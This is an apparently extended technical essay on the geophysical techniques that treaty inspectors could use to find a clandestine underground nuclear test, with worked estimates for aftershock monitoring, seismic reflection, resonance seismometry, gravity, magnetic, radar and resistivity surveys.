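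If a state requests an inspection on the day of the explosion, the treaty's deadlines have the team starting work by day 9, when the aftershock rate is a ninth of its day-1 level, and the initial period ending by day 29. With p at 1, the number of aftershocks between two dates is K times the natural logarithm of their ratio. The team would miss 2.2K aftershocks between day 1 and day 9, and 1.2K would occur while it was monitoring. If the state took three weeks to prepare its case, only 0.5K would occur during monitoring, which would run from day 30 to day 50.

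In practice, p depends on the rock. Ford and Labak fitted the law to recordings from three sites and combined it with the usual relation between the numbers of large and small events. Their formula for the daily rate of aftershocks is 10^(a + bΔM) × t^(−p), where a and b come from the recordings and ΔM is the explosion's magnitude minus that of the weakest aftershock counted. The table shows the rates for an explosion of magnitude 4 and aftershocks down to magnitude −2, so ΔM is 6.

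| Rock | p | Aftershocks per day, day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, Kazakhstan | 1.06 | 3,400 | 300 | 90 |
| Stronger tuff, Nevada | 1.36 | 2,700 | 120 | 26 |
| Weaker tuff, Nevada | 1.53 | 1,600 | 47 | 9 |

These rates count every aftershock that occurs, and a real network would miss many of the weakest. The figures for weaker tuff also rest on very few measurements. Still, the difference between rocks is large enough to affect an inspection. A team that started a month late would have dozens of aftershocks a day to work with in granite, but in weak tuff it might struggle to get a good location.

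The model has had mixed results on later blasts. In *Aftershocks of a Chemical Explosion in Granite from the Source Physics Experiment* (2020), Ford compared its predictions with the aftershocks of a 5-tonne charge in Nevada. The model badly underestimated the number of aftershocks in the first few hours and fitted well only when the count began three hours after the blast. This early error matters little to inspectors who arrive days later. Two smaller charges at the same site, of about 90 kilograms and 1 tonne, produced no observed aftershocks, although the model predicted one or two in the first week. With so few expected, the absence of any could easily be due to chance.

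In a separate series in loose sediment, a 50-ton explosion set off thousands of aftershocks and a 10-ton explosion hundreds, but two 1-ton explosions produced no observed aftershocks, according to *Analysis of Source Physics Experiment Explosion Triggered Aftershocks* (2020). A lack of detected aftershocks is therefore poor evidence that no explosion occurred, at least where the suspected yield is very low.

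### Explosions, earthquakes and mines

Explosions produce fewer and smaller aftershocks than earthquakes of similar size. An earthquake's largest aftershock is on average 1.2 magnitude units weaker than the main shock, a pattern known as Båth's law. For explosions, Ford and Walter found an average gap of about 2.5 units at both the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and the American one in Nevada. The largest aftershock of a magnitude 4 earthquake would typically be about magnitude 2.8, while that of an explosion of the same size would be about 1.5.

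The gaps for explosions and earthquakes overlap a lot, despite their different averages. In Nevada, most of the gaps for explosions lay between 1 and 4 units, a range that includes the earthquake average. For two tests, Dauphin and Leyden, the gap was less than 1 unit because the largest "aftershock" was the collapse of the cavity. North Korea's 2017 test also had a large collapse, between 0.8 and 2 units weaker than the explosion, depending on how seismologists measured it. A cavity collapse can make an explosion look more like an earthquake by this measure. Inspectors would also probably not have recorded the largest aftershock themselves, since most of the activity would be over before they arrived.

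The rate at which aftershocks decline is even less useful for telling explosions from earthquakes, because it is similar for both. Vallejos and McKinnon (2009), in *Omori's Law Applied to Mining-Induced Seismicity and Re-entry Protocol Development*, found that the same law also adequately described 163 aftershock sequences in Canadian mines. Mine tremors are harder for inspectors to rule out than earthquakes because, like a test's aftershocks, they can be shallow and tightly clustered. A state that wanted to hide a test might well choose a mining district for that reason. The team would need to compare the location of the tremors with mine maps and blasting records.

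Aftershocks also do not distinguish nuclear explosions from chemical ones. The 1993 chemical explosion in Nevada had essentially the same aftershock behaviour as nearby nuclear tests, and Ford and Walter found no reported evidence of a difference for explosions of similar size and burial.

### Sending waves into the ground

Inspectors can make the waves for an active survey with a sledgehammer, a falling weight, an explosive charge or a vibrator, which presses a plate against the ground and shakes it through a range of frequencies. Lines of geophones, small sensors of ground motion, record the waves that come back. The crew repeats each shot and adds the recordings together, which strengthens the signal while random noise partly cancels. Combining nine recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio about threefold.

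A reflection survey records the part of a seismic wave's energy that bounces back wherever the rock's density or wave speed changes. In *Application of Active Seismic and Electrical Methods*, Sweeney and Mellors (2014) describe their survey of the site of a 1985 test in Nevada. In one model that fitted their data, S waves travelled at about 1,300 metres per second in intact rock and 817 in the rubble. If the two had the same density, a broad boundary between them would reflect about 23 per cent of an S wave's amplitude. The wall of an air-filled cavity would reflect nearly all of it, since S waves cannot travel through air.

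The echo's arrival time gives the depth. For a small cavity 183 metres down in the same intact rock, an S wave takes 0.28 seconds to get there and back if the source and the geophone are directly above. If both are 100 metres to one side, it takes 0.32 seconds. The echoes form an arch when plotted along the survey line, with its top over the cavity, whereas a flat rock layer gives a straight line. A pipe, boulder or cave can also produce an arch.

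Refraction surveys use waves that travel down to a faster layer, run along it and return to the surface. Far enough from the source, these waves arrive before those that took the direct route. A rubble chimney that cuts through the fast layer delays and weakens them. In fan shooting, the crew lays geophones in an arc at equal distances from the source, so waves through uniform ground reach them all at about the same time. A late arrival suggests slow rock somewhere along that path. The CTBTO suggests using fan shooting to search larger areas and reflection lines to examine what it finds.

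Tomography combines the travel times of seismic waves along many crossing paths to map wave speed underground, much as a medical scanner builds an image from X-rays. It works best with sources and sensors on all sides of the target. Inspectors will usually have them only at the surface, because the treaty permits drilling only to obtain radioactive samples.

Waves can also travel around a small cavity. At the speeds from the Nevada model, an S wave that passes straight through 30 metres of rubble arrives 14 milliseconds late. But if the source and the geophone are on opposite sides of the cavity, each 180 metres from its centre, the path around the rubble is only about a metre longer than the straight line, and a wave that takes it arrives just 1 millisecond late. The first arrival may therefore look almost normal, and its amplitude and the waves that follow it can be more informative than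 its timing.

### Wavelength and resolution

The smallest target a survey can resolve depends on the wavelength, which is the wave's speed divided by its frequency. At 1,300 metres per second and 50 hertz, the wavelength is 26 metres. As a rule of thumb, a reflection survey can separate two surfaces, such as the top and bottom of a cavity, if they are at least a quarter of a wavelength apart, which here is 6.5 metres.

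Sideways resolution is much worse. Before processing, each echo combines reflections from a patch with a radius of about √(wavelength × depth / 2). At a depth of 183 metres, the radius is 49 metres, so the patch is nearly 100 metres across, about three times the width of the cavity from a 1-kiloton test. The cavity would appear as an arch of echoes with no recognisable outline. A processing step called migration can shrink the arch towards its source, but only if the velocity model is good.

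Higher frequencies give a sharper picture because their wavelengths are shorter, only 13 metres at 100 hertz. But rock absorbs them faster, so they may be too weak to detect when they return. Sweeney and Mellors expected this kind of problem in Nevada's layered tuff, and reflections there did prove a poor guide to the chimney. Surface waves, which travel along the ground and reach deeper at lower frequencies, gave a clearer anomaly. The contractor recommended sensor lines 2.5 times as long as the target's depth, or about 460 metres for a cavity 183 metres deep.

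Simulations give more encouraging results for reflection. Camacho and De Basabe (2025), in *2-D Seismic Reflection Method for Identifying Caverns Generated by Underground Nuclear Explosions*, modelled waves in cavities and fractured rock, and report that they could recover a cavity's size and location even in complex geology. Simulation is an easier test than fieldwork, because the modeller knows far more about the rock than an inspector would. Time is also a constraint. Sweeney and Mellors' experienced crew of five needed seven days to collect data at one known site, and processing took longer still. At that pace, one crew could survey only four such sites in the 32 days available for active methods.

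### Resonance seismometry

Russia proposed and strongly promoted resonance seismometry during the treaty negotiations, but the treaty does not define it. Sweeney and Harben (2010), in *OSI Passive Seismic Experiment at the Former Nevada Test Site*, relied on late-1990s workshop presentations by Russian experts to work out what the negotiators meant. They concluded that it was a passive method, in which waves from distant earthquakes make a cavity reverberate. The few examples they knew of all involved cavities whose locations were already known. The CTBTO now uses the term for both active and passive methods.

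The basic physics is sound. An air-filled cavity can ring at particular frequencies, as the air in a bottle does when someone blows across the top. Schneider, Esterhazy and colleagues (2017), in *Resonance Seismometry*, give the frequencies for a spherical cavity:

f = j′v / (2πR)

R is the cavity's radius, v is the speed of sound in the gas inside it, and j′ is a number that depends on the pattern of vibration and whose lowest value is about 2.08. In a 15-metre-radius cavity filled with air, where sound travels at 340 metres per second, the lowest frequency is about 7.5 hertz, which an ordinary seismometer can easily record. In principle, inspectors could calculate the cavity's size from the frequency if they knew the gas's composition and temperature.

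A cavity's ringing is hard to detect from outside. Air is so much lighter and softer than rock that only about 0.02 per cent of a wave's energy gets through the cavity wall at each crossing. In Schneider and colleagues' model, the first pulse scattered by the cavity dominates, and the ringing appears only in the faint vibrations that follow. Wind, traffic and machinery shake the ground at the same frequencies as the ringing. The same researchers found sharp peaks of the expected kind in recordings from above a working Finnish mine, but human activity had caused them. A cavity that has filled with rubble may not ring at all.

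Researchers have therefore begun looking for other effects on passing waves. The onset-delay method compares when a distant earthquake's waves reach neighbouring stations, since rubble should slow them slightly. Häfner, Joswig and Walter, who developed the method, hope to use it to narrow a test's location to a few metres (*Advancing the Onset-Delay-Method for Resonance Seismometry*, 2025). That seems optimistic, because waves from distant earthquakes have usually lost their high frequencies. At 2 hertz, an S wave in the Nevada rock would have a wavelength of 650 metres, more than twenty times the width of a 1-kiloton cavity. The method would have a much better chance of detecting a tall, wide chimney.

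Another approach uses the ground's constant background vibration and needs no earthquakes. Kristekova, Kristek and Moczo, in *Analysis of Seismic Ambient Noise for Resonance Seismometry OSI Technique*, measure the power of this vibration within a chosen range of frequencies at many points and look for places where it is higher. They have tested the method on recordings from a site in Hungary, and Koivisto, Brodic and colleagues, in *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Seismic Techniques*, include both methods in the CTBTO's new plan for resonance surveys. Soft soil can also amplify background vibration, so a high reading still needs checking by some other means.

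Trials at old American test sites have been discouraging. Sweeney and Harben found no clear difference between stations near the rubble of a 1964 test and stations farther away. *Using Passive Seismic Methods to Detect Underground Cavities* (Mellors, Matzel and Sweeney, 2015) reported no clear resonance at another site. The trial at the 1964 site was not a fair test of what inspectors would find, because the rubble was nearly 46 years old, safety rules kept the sensors off the ground directly above the explosion, and the sensors recorded only vertical motion. Even under better conditions, though, very little of a passing wave's path lies in the damaged zone, and the soil under each sensor can easily change the signal more than the rubble does.

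As late as 2025, the onset-delay method's developers described resonance seismometry as "only vaguely defined". The treaty's list of techniques is closed, but such a vague term gives inspectors room to use methods that negotiators in the 1990s had not thought of. Sweeney and Harben openly stretched the term to cover any passive seismic method that reveals something about the ground. An inspected state could object to such a broad reading, and inspectors would find little in the treaty text to support it.

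## Gravity and magnetic surveys

Gravity and magnetic surveys measure small local variations in the Earth's gravitational and magnetic fields. A gravimeter responds to missing mass, so it can in principle detect the cavity itself. A magnetometer responds mainly to iron and steel, so it is better at finding what the testers left near the surface. Inspectors may use both methods in the continuation period, by which time they should have aftershock locations to work from. Gravity surveys depend heavily on those locations because the surveys are slow and the signal from a deep cavity is about as small as the error of a good field instrument.

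### How much gravity a void removes

Take an empty spherical void of radius R, with its centre at depth z. If the surrounding rock is denser than the void's contents by Δρ, the missing mass is the sphere's volume times that difference, (4/3)πR³Δρ. A sphere attracts objects outside it as if all its mass were at its centre, so Newton's law gives the reduction in gravity directly above the void:

Δg = (4/3)πGΔρR³ / z²

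G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in SI units. For a radius of 20 metres, a depth of 300 metres and a density difference of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, the missing mass is about 84,000 tonnes and the peak anomaly, Δg, is about 6 microgals (1 microgal is 10^-8 metres per second squared). The Earth's full gravity is about 980 million microgals.

The cavity from a 1-kiloton test, 15 metres in radius and 183 metres down, would produce a gravity anomaly of 7 microgals. The anomaly is proportional to the cube of the radius, so an error in the radius matters a great deal. The CTBTO's figure of 17 metres for a cavity at a depth of 200 metres gives an anomaly of only 1 microgal if it really is a diameter, but almost 9 if it is a radius. For the same reason, a large excavated hall is much easier to detect than a small explosion cavity.

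At a horizontal distance x from the centre, the anomaly is the peak value divided by (1 + x²/z²)^(3/2), where z is the depth. It falls to half its peak at a distance of about 0.77 times the depth, so the anomaly of the 300-metre-deep void is about 460 metres wide at half its peak. This width makes it harder to distinguish from the effects of soil and rock, which also vary over hundreds of metres.

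Another reason to treat 6 microgals as optimistic is that the calculation assumes the rock was removed, as it is when builders excavate a hall, whereas an explosion only pushes it outwards. Where this closes pores in the surrounding rock, it creates a denser shell whose extra mass cancels some of the cavity's missing mass. The effect should be greatest in porous rock.

### Taking a reading and correcting it

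Most field gravimeters hang a small mass on a spring and measure how far gravity stretches it. The operator sets the meter on firm ground, levels it and waits for a steady reading. Wind, soft ground and passing trucks make the reading worse. The spring and electronics also change slowly, so the reading at a fixed point drifts over the day. For this reason, only the differences between stations are considered accurate (Kennedy, Pool and Carruth, 2021, *Procedures for Field Data Collection, Processing, Quality Assurance and Quality Control*).

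To measure the drift, the crew returns regularly to one station, the base, and fits a line to the readings taken there over time. Subtracting this line also removes most of the tide, the change in gravity as the Moon and Sun move relative to the site. *Gravity Methods*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, recommends a base reading every one to two hours, which is often enough that the tide changes nearly linearly between readings.

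The remaining corrections depend on where each station is. Gravity increases towards the poles and decreases with height. A station on higher ground also has more rock beneath it, and the pull of that rock offsets about a third of the decrease with height. Nearby hills and valleys both reduce the reading, because a hill pulls the mass in the meter upwards and a valley lacks rock that would have pulled it down.

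| Effect | Size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Varies between meters | Repeat readings at the base |
| Tide | Up to 240 microgals | Calculation, or removal along with drift |
| Latitude | 0.8 microgals per metre north or south, at 45 degrees | Standard formula |
| Height, including the rock below | 2 microgals per centimetre | Levelling to 1–2 centimetres |
| Terrain | About 100 microgals on a site with 3 metres of relief | A model of the surrounding ground |

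The latitude figure comes from a formula in Washington University in St. Louis' *Gravity Survey Corrections*, and the other figures are from the EPA guide. A 3-centimetre error in a station's height would produce a false anomaly as large as the one from the 300-metre-deep void. Measuring positions and heights can therefore take up half the work of a survey.

Height and terrain corrections also depend on the density of the ground, which inspectors will not know exactly. The EPA estimates that a 10 per cent error in the near-surface density causes an error of 6 microgals for a height difference of 1 metre and 60 microgals for 10 metres. A test in mountains would therefore be somewhat harder to detect with gravity surveys, even if inspectors had perfect gravimeters.

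After the corrections, the analyst subtracts the broad regional trend to leave the local anomalies. Analysts estimate the trend by fitting a smooth curve to the data, either by eye or by computer. Choosing the curve requires judgement, particularly for a deep cavity, because a curve that is too flexible will follow the 460-metre-wide dip, and subtracting it will remove the dip along with the regional trend.

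### What the instruments can detect

Kennedy and colleagues estimate that good field meters are accurate to around 3–10 microgals. Eiken (2020), in *Experiences with relative microgravity surveying*, reports that frequent repeat readings can bring the usual figure down to 1–3 microgals. The void's 6-microgal signal is therefore borderline detectable, before allowing for errors in the corrections. On a site with uneven ground and variable soil, the EPA expects a further 25 to 86 microgals of error that is difficult to reduce.

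Averaging reduces some of this error. On a grid with stations 50 metres apart, about 66 stations would lie inside the void's half-strength circle. If each station's reading had an independent error of 5 microgals, the error of their average would be 0.6 microgals, and the anomaly would be clear. But errors from geology are not independent. Soil that is thicker than average at one station is probably thicker at the next too, and more readings there would only measure the soil's effect more precisely.

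This also limits how much a better instrument can help. Quantum gravimeters, which time the fall of a cloud of very cold atoms, are more sensitive than spring meters and do not drift. In *How useful are (quantum technology) gravity measurements for on-site inspection?*, Tuckwell, Metje and Boddice simulated surveys over several kinds of target to find the smallest radius that gave a 75 per cent chance of detection. For a blast chamber at a depth of 20 metres, the smallest radius was 8.5 metres with a standard Scintrex spring meter and 7.2 metres with a quantum gravimeter. They concluded that a tenfold more sensitive instrument would not be ten times better for inspectors.

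This is partly because the formula uses the cube of the radius, so even a tenfold lower detection threshold would reduce the required radius by only a little over half. The simulated improvement was much smaller, at 10–15 per cent, so most of the noise probably came from the site rather than the meter. By the formula, an empty sphere with a radius of 8.5 metres at that depth would produce an anomaly of at least 50 microgals. If the simulated noise is realistic, the published accuracy of gravimeters is a poor guide to what inspectors could find.

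Quantum gradiometers measure the difference in gravity between two heights, which cancels much of the vibration and sharpens the edges of shallow objects. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, drove one over a buried room and a water reservoir in Wuhan, China. It clearly separated the two structures, which an earlier survey with a CG-5 spring meter had not done, and the team worked out the depth of the water to within a few centimetres. But the roofs were only about half a metre down. A gradient falls with the cube of depth, so the void at 300 metres would produce 0.4 eötvös (the unit of gravity gradient), whereas the team's two surveys of the same line differed by 15 eötvös on average.

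The vehicle also rocked in light wind, and levelling the instrument took up to five minutes at some points. *Gravity to Cavity* (Peng, Wang and Li, 2025), a review, still describes quantum gravimetry as mainly experimental. For the deep cavity, a well-run survey with an ordinary gravimeter is probably better for now.

### Water and rubble

Water weakens the signal because it replaces some of the missing mass. If the 300-metre-deep void filled completely, the density difference would fall from 2,500 to 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre, and the anomaly from 6.2 to 3.7 microgals. Most deep cavities below the water table will fill eventually, so delaying the inspection helps the tester here as well.

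Groundwater elsewhere on the site also complicates the survey. Kennedy and colleagues give a figure of 41.9 microgals per metre of water, so a broad layer of water only 15 centimetres thick has the same effect on gravity as the whole void, but with the opposite sign. EPA's *Gravity Method*, a newer guide, summarises a survey in Colorado in which gravity fell by 42 microgals at a well after pumping lowered the water table by 7.2 metres. Inspectors would need to ask about nearby wells and check whether any were pumping during the survey.

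Collapse usually makes a cavity easier to detect, because it moves some of the empty space closer to the surface. *Evaluation of Cavity Collapse and Surface Crater Formation* (Pawloski, 2012) gives a rule of thumb that the chimney left by a collapse is 5.5 cavity radii high, give or take 2. For a cavity with a 20-metre radius at a depth of 300 metres, the top of the chimney would be about 190 metres below the surface.

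If the empty space is spread evenly through a narrow column between depths a and b, the peak anomaly becomes GM/(ab), where M is the missing mass. With a at 190 metres and b at 300 metres, the peak is 9.8 microgals, more than 50% larger than before the collapse. If all the empty space were at the top of the column, the anomaly would be about 15 microgals, but this is an upper limit because some of the space always remains as gaps in the broken rock.

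The best evidence that gravity surveys can find a real test comes from Salut, the 1985 Nevada explosion whose chimney Sweeney and Mellors surveyed with seismic methods. *Integrated Geophysical Analysis at a Legacy Test Site* (Yang, Mellors and colleagues, 2015) reports a clear gravity low in the area of the explosion, even though it took place about 600 metres down and left no crater. Evidently a denser shell did not fully offset the missing mass.

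Salut was much larger than the tests that inspectors are most likely to look for. Its announced yield is 20 to 150 kilotons, and Pawloski calculates a cavity radius of 62 metres for the top of that range. Instruments in the shaft showed that the collapse reached to within about 275 metres of the surface. For volcanic rock with a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the column formula gives a peak anomaly of about 80 microgals for the highest yield and 11 for the lowest. The surveyors also knew where to look. Their success is some evidence that surveys can detect large, collapsed cavities, but little evidence that they can find a 1-kiloton cavity at an unknown position.

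### Four hundred thousand stations

A grid with stations 50 metres apart has 400 stations per square kilometre, so the largest inspection area would need 400,000 stations. For comparison, the US Geological Survey's *Principal Facts for About 16,000 Gravity Stations in the Nevada Test Site* (Harris, Ponce and colleagues, 1989) covers the whole test site and its surroundings.

According to the EPA guide, a crew can typically measure eight to ten stations between base readings one to two hours apart, or 32 to 80 stations in an eight-hour day. At those rates, 400,000 stations would take 5,000 to 12,500 crew-days. To finish in the 32 days available for active methods, the team would need about 160 to 390 crews, but the treaty limits the whole team to 40 people. This estimate excludes the time needed to survey the stations' heights and to take the second reading at every station that the EPA recommends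 for more precise work.

A coarser grid would be sensible for deep targets, because their anomalies are wide. Spacing the stations 200 metres apart would reduce their number to 25,000, but measuring them would still take 10 to 24 crews the full 32 days. That grid would have only a few stations over each deep cavity, too few to average out the noise, and it would miss most shallow tunnels.

A gravity survey is much more practical once aftershocks have narrowed the search area. If that area is a circle with a radius of 300 metres, the team could survey a square kilometre around it, to include enough normal ground for comparison. One crew would need 6 to 14 days to take measurements at about 440 stations. The crew could survey two or three such areas before the inspection ended, or perhaps five if the terrain was easy.

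### Finding steel

The Earth's magnetic field measures roughly 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla, depending on location. Iron and steel distort it because the field magnetises them and they often keep some magnetism of their own. An inspector walks along parallel lines with a magnetometer, without steel tools or boots that could affect the reading. At a metre per second, with lines 2 metres apart, covering a square kilometre takes about 140 hours, so this method too is suited to small areas.

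The magnetic field varies during the day because of electric currents high in the atmosphere. A second magnetometer at a fixed point, the base station, records this variation so that the team can subtract it. CTBTO's *Honing airborne technique skills* describes inspectors practising how to install a base station and how to launch and receive a magnetometer that flies with a helicopter.

From a distance, a compact steel object acts as a dipole, a small bar magnet with a north and a south pole. The two poles nearly cancel each other, so the field falls with the cube of distance:

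B = (μ₀/4π) × 2m/r³

B is the field along the magnet's axis, m is its magnetic moment, and μ₀/4π is 10^-7 in SI units. For a moment of 1,000 ampere square metres, which might correspond to one to ten tonnes of steel, the anomaly is about 7 nanotesla at 30 metres. A survey can readily detect that on magnetically quiet ground. At 300 metres the anomaly is 0.007 nanotesla. *Amorphous wire micro-magnetic sensor for OSI magnetic field mapping* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a new drone sensor with a resolution of 0.05 nanotesla, which is still seven times too coarse. No magnetic sensor can detect steel beside the explosion point.

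The steel to look for is therefore near the top of the shaft. At Salut, Sweeney and Mellors found the site still littered with cables and construction debris 27 years later, and the shaft still had a steel pipe 2.4 metres wide and 43 metres long. Yang and colleagues used magnetic data to locate casings and pipes there. Inspectors can use such a find to work out where someone drilled, which may be more useful than a vague gravity low, but a careful tester would also find this evidence the easiest to remove.

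Rowlands, Labak and colleagues report in *The application of airborne remote sensing during an On-Site Inspection* that a steel-cased shaft can produce an anomaly of thousands of nanotesla on the ground. But at the height of a typical aerial survey, the anomaly is no larger than the daily variation in the Earth's field. The field of a long vertical casing weakens somewhat more slowly with distance than a dipole's, because the lower pole is too far away to cancel much of the upper pole's field. Close to the top, it falls with the square of distance rather than the cube. A field of 3,000 nanotesla at 2 metres would fall to about 5 at 50 metres, while a dipole's would fall to 0.2.

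Crews can tow the magnetometer on a cable, in a housing called a bird, to keep it away from the helicopter's metal. The helicopter must fly low, which is dangerous over steep ground. At 100 kilometres an hour, with lines 100 metres apart, it could cover the largest inspection area in about 100 hours of flying, plus time for turns and refuelling. A helicopter magnetic survey is the only gravity or magnetic survey that could realistically cover the whole area, but the inspected state may refuse it.

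Drones can fly lower. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *UAV Based Magnetic Field Mapping Solution to OSI*, propose one that would detect metal at depths of 3 to 60 metres and map 20,000 square metres an hour. At that rate, one drone would need 50 hours to map a square kilometre. A depth of 3 metres seems reasonable for small objects, and 60 metres for several tonnes of steel. Gaya Pique, Rowlands and colleagues (2023), in *Magnetic Field Mapping for On-Site Inspection Purposes*, describe how the CTBTO modelled the magnetic anomalies of different buried objects, then surveyed a site in central Italy on the ground, just above it and from the air. Such work should help inspectors decide how low to fly and how closely to space their survey lines.

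Magnetic surveys can sometimes detect changes in deep rock as well. Basalt and some other volcanic rocks contain a lot of magnetite, so a cavity in them causes a magnetic anomaly. In rock with a magnetisation of 1 ampere per metre, a void with a radius of 20 metres removes a moment of about 33,500 ampere square metres. At 300 metres, the anomaly is a quarter of a nanotesla, more than thirty times that of the steel. Heat and shock can also change the magnetism of the rock around the cavity. If they demagnetised the rock out to a radius of 60 metres, the anomaly would be 27 times larger, or nearly 7 nanotesla.

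Strongly magnetic rock is rarely uniform, which limits what a magnetic survey can find there. Lava flows and buried ridges can produce anomalies of hundreds of nanotesla, enough to hide both the rock altered by the explosion and a good deal of steel. Fences, pipelines and old mine equipment add further anomalies. The method works best in weakly magnetic rock such as limestone, where it can find casing but has almost no chance of detecting the cavity.

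### One anomaly, many possible causes

Even perfect gravity data cannot determine what is underground. For a buried sphere, the radius R and density difference Δρ appear in the formula only as the product R³Δρ, so a large sphere with a small density difference can produce the same readings as a small one with a large difference. The empty 20-metre void, for example, would give the same readings at every surface station as a body of rock 43 metres in radius and 10 per cent less dense than its surroundings.

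Depth is also ambiguous, because a wide, shallow body can produce the same curve as a compact, deep one. The anomaly's width gives the depth if the source is known to be a sphere. But soil 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre less dense than the bedrock could produce the same anomaly as the void at 300 metres if it were only about 15 centimetres thicker in the middle of a broad hollow. The width does rule out some sources, since an anomaly 50 metres wide cannot come from a compact void 300 metres down.

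Zhang and colleagues' survey shows how easily a gravity anomaly can seem to confirm a wrong guess. They had seen an underground entrance and suspected a civil defence tunnel, and the 150-microgal anomaly they measured with a spring gravimeter was consistent with one. Only the gradiometer survey suggested something more complicated, and they had to go inside to establish that it was a room and a reservoir. Inspectors who already have a theory about an entrance could make the same mistake, and under managed access they might not be able to go inside and check.

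The rock around a void can distort gravity-based estimates of the void's size. *Surface Geophysical Observations on the Great Cavern, Felsőpetény Testing Area* (Issawy, 2017) compared gravity readings over a known cavern in Hungary with the values expected from the void alone. The measured gravity low was stronger than expected, possibly because the rock above the cavern was also less dense than its surroundings. An inspector who attributed the whole anomaly to empty space would have overestimated the cavern's size.

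Other measurements narrow the possibilities. Rock samples and geological maps limit the plausible densities, and a seismic reflection can fix the depth of a boundary. The 2021 paper *Dense seismic array study of a legacy underground nuclear test* reports that seismic waves travel slowly through a zone about 200 metres below the site of the Haddock test in Nevada, which is probably an air-filled cavity left by a partial collapse. Once inspectors know the depth of a void, they can calculate the missing mass from the strength of its gravity anomaly, and estimate its volume if it is empty.

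Yang and colleagues fitted a single density model for Salut to the seismic and gravity data together, using electromagnetic measurements to place the boundaries between rock layers. This rules out models that fit one kind of data but not the other. The CTBTO has tried the same combination of methods over caves in the Austrian Alps (Koivisto, Rowlands and colleagues, 2023, *Advances in Development of Geophysical Seismic and Non-Seismic Techniques*).

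Civil engineers usually drill to resolve what a gravity survey leaves uncertain. In Orléans, France, a survey summarised by the EPA found gravity lows that seemed to continue a known cave system, and boreholes then struck water-filled voids. Treaty inspectors need the Council's approval to drill, so they would have to make the case for a borehole while several explanations of their gravity map were still possible.

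## Ground-penetrating radar and electrical methods

The last methods in paragraph 69(g) are ground-penetrating radar and "electrical conductivity measurements". Radar records the echoes of radio waves from buried objects and can give a sharp picture, but usually only of the top few metres. Electrical methods measure how easily current flows through the ground. They can reach a hundred metres or more, but with much less detail, and they respond more strongly to metal and water than to a small, deep, air-filled cavity. Both methods are therefore better at finding what the testers left near the surface than at finding the cavity.

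### Radar echoes

A radar crew pushes or tows a transmitting and a receiving antenna over the ground at walking pace. The transmitter emits pulses a few nanoseconds long, at frequencies of 25 to 1,500 megahertz, according to EPA's *Ground Penetrating Radar (GPR)*. Part of each pulse bounces back wherever there is a change in the ground's relative permittivity (ε), which describes how strongly a material polarises in an electric field. Relative permittivity is 1 for air, 4 to 8 for limestone and 80 for water, according to the University of British Columbia's teaching page *Ground Penetrating Radar*.

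If a radar wave strikes a boundary head-on, the reflected fraction of its amplitude is (√ε₁ − √ε₂) / (√ε₁ + √ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the permittivities above and below the boundary. For rock with a permittivity of 9 over an air-filled void, the fraction is one half. A flooded void also reflects about half the amplitude, but the echo is inverted. Steel reflects nearly all of the wave.

The echo's travel time gives the depth of the buried object. A radar wave travels through the ground at c/√ε, where c is the speed of light and ε is the ground's relative permittivity. In ground with a permittivity of 9, the wave covers 0.1 metres per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 60 nanoseconds has gone 3 metres down and 3 metres back. If the permittivity were really 16, the object would be only 2.25 metres down.

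The crew can check the speed without digging. As the antennas move away from a pipe, its echo arrives later, producing the same kind of arch as in a seismic reflection survey. If the echo takes 60 nanoseconds (t₀) directly above the pipe and 72 nanoseconds (t) from 2 metres (x) to one side, the speed is 2x / √(t² − t₀²), or 0.1 metres per nanosecond.

### Why moist ground stops radar

The ground's conductivity, σ, usually limits how deep radar can reach, because the wave drives small electric currents in the ground and loses energy as heat. As long as the conductivity is too low to affect the wave's speed much, the loss is approximately:

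attenuation = 1.64σ / √ε decibels per metre

Here σ is in millisiemens per metre, and every 10 decibels is a tenfold loss of power. Moist soil with some clay might have a conductivity of 10 and a permittivity of 9, which gives a loss of about 5.5 decibels per metre. The signal travels down and back, so absorption reduces it by 33 decibels for an object 3 metres down, leaving about a two-thousandth of the power. For an object 10 metres down, the loss is 109 decibels, which leaves less than a ten-billionth.

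With a conductivity of 1 instead, the loss is 0.55 decibels per metre, and the wave loses only 11 decibels on the round trip to the object at 10 metres. Sensors & Software's *Estimating GPR Penetration*, a radar manufacturer's guide, gives a simpler rule: the penetration depth in metres is 40 divided by the conductivity. This gives 4 metres for the moist soil and 40 for the drier ground. The rule agrees with the formula, which gives a round-trip loss of about 44 decibels in both cases.

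Higher radar frequencies give a sharper picture but fade faster in the ground, as with seismic waves. Where radar waves travel at 0.1 metres per nanosecond, the wavelength is 1 metre at 100 megahertz and 20 centimetres at 500 megahertz, so a crew looking for cables would choose a higher frequency than one looking for a tunnel.

The EPA cites radar depths of up to 50 metres in dry sand and gravel and 100 metres in ice, but warns that wet clay or salty water near the surface can cut the range to centimetres. If a 1-kiloton explosion leaves a cavity centred 183 metres down, the cavity's roof is 168 metres below the surface. At a conductivity of 1 millisiemens per metre, absorption alone would weaken an echo from the roof by about 184 decibels, far more than a field radar can compensate for. Very dry granite can have a hundredth of that conductivity and would absorb little of the wave, but the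 wave would still weaken as it spread out and scattered off cracks.

The CTBTO plans to use radar to look for the shallow remains of a test's infrastructure. A crew moving at 1 metre per second along lines 1 metre apart would need nearly 280 hours to cover a square kilometre. Radar therefore makes sense for examining a suspicious patch of disturbed soil or a possible tunnel entrance after the team has located it by another method.

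### Electrical resistivity tomography

Electrical resistivity tomography uses rows of electrodes to map the ground's resistance to current. The crew hammers metal stakes into the soil at equal intervals and connects them to a control box. The box sends current into the ground through two stakes and measures the voltage between two others. Using separate pairs keeps poor contact between stake and soil from distorting the voltage reading.

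From a single electrode, the current I spreads out through a hemisphere, so in uniform ground of resistivity ρ the voltage at a distance r is ρI / (2πr). Adding the effects of both current electrodes gives the resistivity from one reading. For four equally spaced electrodes, with the current entering and leaving at the outer two, it is:

ρ_a = 2πa × V / I

Here a is the spacing between neighbouring electrodes and V is the voltage between the inner two. A spacing of 10 metres, a current of 0.1 amperes and a voltage of 0.16 volts give a resistivity of about 100 ohm-metres. Conductivity is the inverse of resistivity, so it is about 10 millisiemens per metre.

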